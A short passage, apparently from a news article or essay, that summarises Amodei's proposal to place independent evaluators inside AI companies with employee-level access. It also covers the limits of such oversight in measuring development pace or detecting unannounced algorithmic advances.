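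Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee, as is sometimes done with bank supervisors. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily, and he writes that the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry. Measuring the pace is hard even from inside, as the wide range of METR's estimate for Anthropic showed. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company has not started a training run, but could not easily rule out that its researchers had found a much better algorithm and were waiting to use it.
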